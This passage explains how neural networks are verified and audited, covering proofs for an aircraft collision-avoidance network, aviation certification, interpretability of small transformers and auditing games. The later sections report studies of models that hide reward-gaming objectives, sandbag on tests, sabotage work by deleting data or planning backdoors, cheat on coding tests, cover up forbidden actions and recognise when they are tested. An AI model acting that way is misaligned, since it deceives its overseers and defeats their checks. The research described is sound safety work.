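The rest of the proof is in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and proceeds one dose at a time:

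1. At the time of a new dose, the total concentration is within the limit.
2. Earlier doses have passed their peaks, because the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to a peak. Their contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most m × dose, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose.
4. The same argument then applies to the next dose, and to every dose after that.

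This division of labour is the most useful idea in the study. The verifier handles thousands of weights and one simple inequality, and the proof assistant handles time and the exponential formula without using the weights. A similar proof for ACAS Xu would need a model of how aircraft move.

The result is still far from a safe medical device. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them. A network that gave almost no drug would pass the safety proof and leave the infection untreated. The formula also simplifies the body by treating it as a single compartment. It assumes that the patient swallows the drug, but doctors normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it.

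The theorem also leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, adding up only the concentrations from the doses that the network gives. The argument could probably cover this, since that amount would normally be falling, but the published statement doesn't. Marabou's result is an axiom in the Rocq proof, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate all of it.

### What an aviation certifier still needs

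A developer who had proved all ten ACAS Xu properties would still need much more evidence before the system could fly. Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification method that tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If that many independent encounters produced no failure, we could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 2 per million encounters (3 divided by 1.5 million), assuming that the simulations resemble real flights. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure.

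The DO-178C method of tracing requirements to code doesn't work for learned weights, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance. EASA published its first guidance in 2021 and extended it in 2024. Developers have to provide evidence about every stage of producing a model, from its requirements and data to the version that runs on the aircraft. The guidance is for models that developers train in advance and then freeze, so the weights can't change in flight.

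Developers start by defining the operating conditions. For ACAS Xu, these include the possible distances, angles and speeds. Property 7, for example, covers distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. For a camera system that detects runways, the conditions would also include the weather, the light and the types of runway.

The operating conditions then determine what data the developer needs. The data has to be accurate, come from a known source and represent the full range of conditions, including rare ones. Data for ACAS Xu is unusually easy to get, because the original table supplies an answer for any situation the developer chooses. A runway detector needs real or simulated pictures, and someone has to label them correctly.

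The developer must also show that the network generalises, meaning it performs well on inputs that weren't in its training data. This requires test data that nobody used to design or train the network. Proofs can add to this evidence. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learning assurance. The 2026 competition includes Collins networks for planning maintenance, and seven tools settled all 62 questions about them.

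The converted version that runs on the aircraft needs its own checks as well.

The network may still meet a situation that its developers did not foresee, so certifiers also look at the system around it. A runtime monitor can check whether the inputs are within the operating conditions and whether the output is plausible. If either check fails, a simpler fallback takes over. For ACAS Xu, the fallback could be a small part of the original table, covering the regions where proofs failed or the network's advice differed from the table's. It has to work quickly because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

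EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been working on a joint standard for aviation systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It was still a draft in late 2025. Its first version is limited to models that learn from labelled examples before use and stay fixed afterwards, a description ACAS Xu would fit.

### Which requirements suit a chatbot

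Some of these requirements would be much harder for a general-purpose model to meet:

| Requirement | Ordinary code under DO-178C | A network like ACAS Xu | A general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceability | From each requirement to lines of code | From the operating conditions to the data | From data to its source, but rarely to a requirement |
| Operating conditions | Part of the requirements | Ranges of a few measured quantities | Almost any text |
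| Evidence about untested inputs | Review, and sometimes proof | Statistics, and proofs for stated ranges | Statistics, if future prompts resemble the tests |
| Response to a failure | Backup systems | A monitor and a simpler fallback | A monitor that blocks the answer or calls a person |

Most of the difficulty comes from defining the operating conditions. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether the training data represents the right situations or whether a test set is a fair sample. Users also deliberately try to defeat an assistant with jailbreaks, a problem that weather doesn't pose for a runway detector. A company could avoid part of this problem by selling a narrower product, such as an assistant that only answers questions about a fixed list of medicines. It could then define the permitted questions, test the assistant on every medicine and reject all other questions.

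Developers can freeze a chatbot's weights, record where its data came from and test the version that customers will use, whatever the chatbot's size. They can also add a monitor, and a safe fallback is easier to provide than for an aircraft because a chatbot can usually decline to answer safely. Detecting when it should decline is harder. A monitor for ACAS Xu can compare a speed with 1,200 feet per second, but a chatbot's monitor has to detect harmful answers. Because nobody can specify exactly what makes an answer harmful, that monitor will usually be another trained network with errors of its own.

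## A network trained on modular addition: reading the algorithm out of the weights

The proofs about the aircraft network use its weights only as numbers in a long calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead study what a network's weights do until they can describe them as an algorithm, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

Their best-known success is with a small transformer, the same type of network as microgpt. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo 113. Counting starts again at 0 after 112, as on a clock, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had one attention stage followed by 512 ReLUs, which researchers in this field call neurons.

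There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them, giving it the answers but no method for adding. It soon got all of these right and most of the others wrong, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

### Adding on a clock face

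The network turned out to add by rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is a turn of 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300° and 3 o'clock at 90°. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two identities from school trigonometry combine the turns:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 + 3, the cosines are 0.5 and 0, and the sines are −0.866 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or 1 o'clock.

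The network then scores every possible answer C with a third identity:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for the rest.

With 113 positions on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next is a turn of k × 3.2°, and this network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the scores of three candidate answers to 70 + 60, if all five circles count equally:

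| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 can hardly tell 25 from 17, but frequency 35 separates them easily.

### How the researchers checked the explanation

The five frequencies show up throughout the network. The table that converts each number into coordinates contains only six non-negligible frequencies, and the later stages use five of them. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximate the grid of weights that turns the neurons' activity into scores with an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

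A pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except those frequencies improved it by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Blocking the ten directions in which the neurons carry the five waves raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

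The evidence for this explanation is about as strong as the evidence for any explanation of a network, but the formula still leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers watch it develop. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the rotation method gradually took over from memorisation, while the loss on unseen pairs hardly moved. Someone who only tested the network during that time would have missed the change.

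But for a claim about this network's behaviour, nobody needs the explanation. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs in a moment.

### The clock and the pizza

A slightly different network can solve the same problem in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. One, with ordinary attention, used the clock method. Another gave every position a constant attention weight, which makes it harder to multiply one number's coordinates by the other's. That network averaged the two points instead.

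On a clock, the point halfway between 11 and 2 lies in the direction of 12:30, and the point halfway between 6 and 7 lies in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 1 on the clock, as does every other pair whose midpoint is on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only needs to identify that line, which the researchers picture as a pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires absolute values rather than multiplication, and two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value.

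The pizza method's score is

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is zero for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, so every answer gets the same score. The network compensates by using several circles. With only one circle it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. For each of those three circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

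Someone reading the two programs would at least have noticed the change to attention. But Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the starting weights can also lead to a different algorithm, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. An explanation, like a test result, therefore applies only to the specific set of weights examined.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are really the same algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one. This is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. It is a fair description of both networks, but predicting mistakes still requires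 the more detailed account, because only the pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

Whether an auditor can read a network's algorithm also depends on the mathematics used to describe it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use nearly every frequency, so they looked much harder to explain. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that one such network is simple if we first write each number as a power of the same number. Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so 2 × 4 = 3⁶ = 1. Multiplying the numbers means adding the exponents, and the network does this addition on a clock. Before anyone tried this, an auditor could easily have concluded that the network had no readable algorithm.

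### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation more strictly, by how much it shortens a proof of a model's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

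Each network's attention stage gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one. The network then copies the numbers into its answer in proportion to their weights. The hardest case for this method should be three copies of the next-largest number, such as 20, 20, 20 and 21. The 21 still gets 1/(1 + 3/3.44), or 53%, of the weight, so the network outputs 21.

If the description were exact, that short argument would cover all 16.8 million sequences, but the ratio varies a little and the copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers. A valid proof has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

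| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network's parts and check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify another part, with crude error bounds | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof relies on the fact that if one of these networks is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right about the more varied sequences that combine those numbers. This cuts the calculation by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the accuracy the proof can guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. Cutting the calculation by another factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

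Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, so the gap between the proved and the actual accuracy is a rough measure of what an explanation misses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any explanation of this kind and cites further work with them by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

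The method is hard to apply to larger networks because small errors accumulate. Suppose a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs. They typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues had this problem even within a single attention stage. Their networks had only one, with no neurons after it, which made them much simpler than a language model. When they simplified each grid of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof became worthless.

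Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The blogger jamesrahenry describes the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest on a related problem. Entrants get a 32-layer network with random weights and must predict its average outputs, with too little computing time to find them by sampling. Good estimates would be useful but would not rule out a rare failure.

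### Tracing one answer through a language model

For language models, researchers have mostly tried to explain one answer at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic train a second network to imitate the model's neurons with up to 30 million "features", of which only about a hundred are active at each token. People can often label these features, for example as "say a word that starts with D". An attribution graph then shows which features led to a particular output.

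In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for their first letters, and lead to a feature for saying "DAG".

For a model with 18 layers, the largest imitation picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, although the researchers had left out the easy ones. When they study a particular prompt, they add back the amounts the imitation misses, so that its output matches exactly. Because this correction guarantees the match, the match isn't evidence that the graph shows the right mechanism. To test the graph, they change some features and check whether the effects agree with it, which they generally do.

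The graphs also take attention as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect its main effect is on attention. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

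Readable labels are weak evidence on their own, because features extracted from networks with random weights can also seem meaningful.

OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse circuits instead made the model itself simpler. The researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. One of the tasks was to close a piece of text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They found a tiny circuit that could do this with the rest of the model removed, and the model failed without that circuit. These two tests resemble the ones on the addition network. However, the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and most of what they computed remained unexplained.

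### Are the neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to features because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts.

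Opinion began to shift in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of extracted features. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was largely a misreading. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

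On this account, a neuron's history usually explains the odd combination of things it detects. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include.

Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) found something similar in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" on two unrelated topics, who wrote the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong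 usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short descriptions written by AI agents predict a neuron's activity. Using these descriptions, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity from the specialised "expert" sections of a Qwen model, which raised its loss by only 2.9%.

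The percentage in the last result can be misleading, because a small share of a large model's neurons can still be many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The study did not test Cammarata's 90%.

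So the neurons may well be readable one at a time, but reading them all would be an enormous task, and we still lack an explanation of how they work together. In another reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field was originally meant partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. An auditor also has most reason to worry about the few per cent of neurons that nobody understands.

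### Finding the smallest circuit

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone would still have to work out which neurons produce a given behaviour. The natural goal is to find the smallest set of neurons that preserves the behaviour. The addition network has 512 neurons, so there are 2⁵¹² possible sets, and no known method finds the smallest one quickly for every network.

A made-up network shows why, with each first-layer neuron standing for a translator and each value in the next layer standing for a language. A language's value is 1 if at least one active translator speaks it and 0 otherwise, computed with the kind of formula that represented logic puzzles in the aircraft case. The output is the number of languages spoken by the active translators. Finding the fewest first-layer neurons that keep the output at its maximum therefore means finding the smallest team of translators who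 speak every language between them. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as verifying networks in general.

That example involves a single input. Checking that a proposed circuit agrees with the whole network on every input can be just as hard. Suppose a network's inputs are all 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if they solve a logic puzzle and 0 otherwise. A circuit with no neurons, which always outputs 0, agrees with this network only if the puzzle has no solution, so checking the circuit would show whether the puzzle has a solution. In 2025, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable, including some that accept approximate answers.

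As with verification, the networks people train may be easier than the worst case. Nanda and colleagues noticed a repeating pattern and knew the right mathematics to analyze it, so they did not need to search through 2⁵¹² sets.

### A second mechanism

An explanation can be correct and still leave out the behaviour an auditor cares about. If someone altered the addition network to answer 0 for 70 + 60 and get every other sum right, the five frequencies would still be there, and the network would be 99.99% accurate. An auditor who read the algorithm from the weights would confidently predict 17. Testing every pair would expose the change, but nobody can test every input to a language model, and an attribution graph for one prompt doesn't rule out a different mechanism on another.

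Compact proofs account for the unexplained parts by assuming the worst about them. But a proof that average accuracy is at least 95.3% still allows the network to be wrong about nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and any of those could be a planted trigger. To exclude a trigger, the proof would have to cover every input in a stated range, as the proofs about the aircraft network do.

In *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the trading firm Jane Street describes a network it built and published in full, weights included, as a puzzle. The network output 0 for almost every input, and solvers had to find out what it did. Jane Street wasn't sure that anyone could. According to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), the file contained 2,721 layers with whole-number weights and came with no training code or description.

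Random testing would have been nearly useless, because a tester would have seen only zeros. After studying the layers for days, one solver could describe them to ChatGPT, which suggested that they computed a standard hash function. The solver confirmed this by comparing the network's outputs with the hash function's.

This explained the mechanism, but not which input would produce a different output, because nobody knows a practical way to run such a hash function backwards. The solver had to guess inputs until one worked. The explanation made guessing faster, since an ordinary program for the hash ran about 1,000 times faster than the network. But if the answer had been a long random string, the solver might never have found it, even after understanding every layer.

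Jane Street designed its network to be difficult, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce a hash function. But a developer who wanted to hide a trigger could build one into a model. An auditor who found a hash check in a model's weights would have good reason to reject the model, even without knowing the trigger.

### What the laboratories now want from interpretability

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

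One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Another is that some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and the company needs to find out why. Anthropic's team now works on monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of particular incidents.

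These tasks don't require a complete account of the weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered, even though most of each model remained unexplained.

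## Models given a hidden objective: what auditors found and with what access

An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be sound or the auditors may have missed a problem. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity with an auditing game, in which one team trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can check whether the auditors found it.

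### A model that writes for its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, even when the high-scoring answers have features users don't want.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later followed the same three stages with an open Llama model:

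1. The model trains on invented documents that describe 52 biases of reward models, for example that they like answers to give a country's population in brackets.
2. It trains to exploit most of these biases. The researchers leave five out.
3. It trains to hide the objective under questioning. This fits one of the invented biases, that reward models give very low scores to answers admitting that flawed training affects a model's behaviour.

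The replicated model also exploited the five biases it had only seen described in text, so it had probably learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models and not just a list of specific behaviors.

In the original game, four teams had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts through an interface and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, used prompts that made the model drop its usual role, and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into features people can label.

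Only one team was restricted to prompts, so we can't tell from the game whether it lost because it lacked access or for another reason, such as bad luck. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that explicitly described the biases. A developer who produced the same objective by accident might have no such documents to search.

A technique that works on one model may fail on a similar one. Marks and colleagues had their model write the user's next message instead of its own, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. When they had it continue a description of the assistant in the third person, 11.4% of the continuations did. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after the third stage.

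People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same game to an agent with tools for chatting with the model, reading its internal activity and searching the data. The agent won 13% of the time, and often lost because it stuck to an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

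### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Auditing one model with one hidden objective teaches us little about auditing in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or keeping a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained each behaviour into models using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method uses examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2), one for each combination.

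The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, since ten guesses at common faults would sometimes include the right one without any investigation.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool was text completion, in which the model continues raw text without user and assistant roles. When a helper model wrote a varied batch of texts to continue, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs. It succeeded in 53.2% when the batches made the model write the user's messages, and in 51.6% when they supplied the opening words of the model's answers. Without the helper, none of these techniques beat chat. The agent often failed to use them, and never tried text completion in two thirds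 of the runs that offered it.

Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in:

| Planted with | Training against confession | Tools that use internal activity, on average | Batches of text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Conversations | Milder | About the same as chat | A modest gain over chat |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
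| Conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

This seems to contradict the 2025 game, where the team without the weights lost. One difference is that the AuditBench agent had no training data to search, and Bricken and colleagues found that searching the data was one of the keys to winning the 2025 game. The techniques that did best here also need more access than many customers get. A chat window doesn't normally let a user write the model's opening words or remove a conversation's roles, so an auditor with only a chat window should expect a result closer to 35.5% than 58.0%.

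Tools for reading internal activity did help with some behaviours. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, though it succeeded in 15 with batches of text completion. In other cases the agent failed to follow up a clue. One model cheated at programming by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up the clue, so these success rates are more useful for comparing tools than for predicting what a good audit would find.

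### Models that hide an ability

A model can also hide its abilities. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Developers choose safeguards partly by testing for dangerous abilities, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, led by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team prepared five models for auditors to examine. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did their best, but the team was allowed to give models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

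The auditors first spent 160 person-hours on prompts, transcripts and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly and wrongly accused all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get one or none right 19% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the first methods are worse than guessing, but it also gives little reason to rely on them.

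Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some honest models, so an auditor can't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a developer who wants to measure a model's capability doesn't need that proof, and Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a precaution. They warn that models with a planted password may be easier to restore than models whose sandbagging wasn't planted.

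### Three saboteurs in a release audit

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and included two versions without that training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

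The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. The auditor had caught the other two in individual conversations, but it left that evidence out when it summarised thousands of conversations, many showing other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations that had scored highest for concerning behaviour.

The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so this was an easy test that a release audit ought to pass. Bowman also missed a clue in how one saboteur responded when the researchers gave it the words "The next time I'm deployed". It continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Its training examples came from a model instructed to commit sabotage, but the researchers had removed the instructions and the private reasoning. They suspect the cause was subliminal learning, the effect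 by which one model passed a preference for owls to another through lists of numbers.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Auditors of real models look for flaws that nobody planted, which may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. An objective that emerged gradually over months of training might leave a fainter trace, spread over more of the model.

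AuditBench partly addresses this by varying how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group an unplanned objective would most resemble, so AuditBench recommends testing tools on many kinds of model.

A planted flaw can also be harder to find than one a model develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about doing so, so an auditor learns nothing from its written reasoning. A model that decided on its own to underperform might write down its plan.

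Auditing tools find some unplanned behaviour. Bricken and colleagues built a second agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. In Claude 4, it also found an unplanned tendency to drift into blissful spiritual talk, which Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. We don't know what share of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours the agent found, because no one has a complete list of them.

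I would therefore give more weight to a method's failures in these games than to its successes, because a method that finds every planted flaw may still miss one that arose in ordinary training.

### The evidence behind a release

When companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on how they trained and tested it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, is a recent example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through it section by section, and its evidence on alignment falls into three groups:

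| Evidence about | Topics in the card | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | An automated audit, pilot use, impossible tasks, honesty, escapes from test environments, tests by the UK AI Security Institute | The model may act differently in other situations |
| Internals | Readings of internal activity, including signs that the model thinks it is in a test | The tools may miss or misread what the model is doing |
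| Training process | A summary of the training, and cheating for reward during it | Outsiders can't replay the run, as they can with Open-1B |

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, covers the training process in more detail, including the training environments, the monitoring of training data, and attempts to defeat the company's own monitoring of reinforcement learning. It also discusses "Goodharting", in which developers optimise a measure until it no longer tracks what they care about. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o's thumbs-up ratings.

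There is no formula for making a decision from this evidence. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low, but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition. On biological threats, for instance, Mowshowitz accepts the company's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it.

The evidence may also be less varied than it looks. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluator models for that earlier card came largely from the same family as the model they evaluated. If the evaluators share that model's assumptions, their agreement is weaker evidence. The post adds that this doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

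### When the model recognises the test

Behavioural evidence is weaker if the model can tell that someone is testing it. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each conversation in the automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings linked this awareness to something the model chose to do. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from the card:

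| Model | Conversations scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. As cheema points out, a model could recognise every test without misleading anyone if it acted the same way regardless. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, which is the number readers of the card most need.

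One way to reduce the problem is to make audits look more like real work. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a model pairs of coding sessions, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. The model mistook the audit for the real session 4.6% of the time in ordinary audits, and 32.8% of the time when the auditor could use real system prompts, tools and codebases.

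The more realistic audits didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its tasks. This result is mildly reassuring, but it covers one model and one kind of misbehaviour, and the audits were still fairly easy to spot. Realistic materials also helped much less when the situation was suspicious. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the judge picked the audit almost 0% of the time even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised this to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewrite raised it to 19.3%.

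### What zero failures can prove

Even a model that has no idea it is in a test can fail too rarely for the testers to notice. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently at random. The probability that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

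Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n tests produce no failures, testers can rule out a failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have given them at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A hundred clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the limit for the simulated aircraft encounters came from it.

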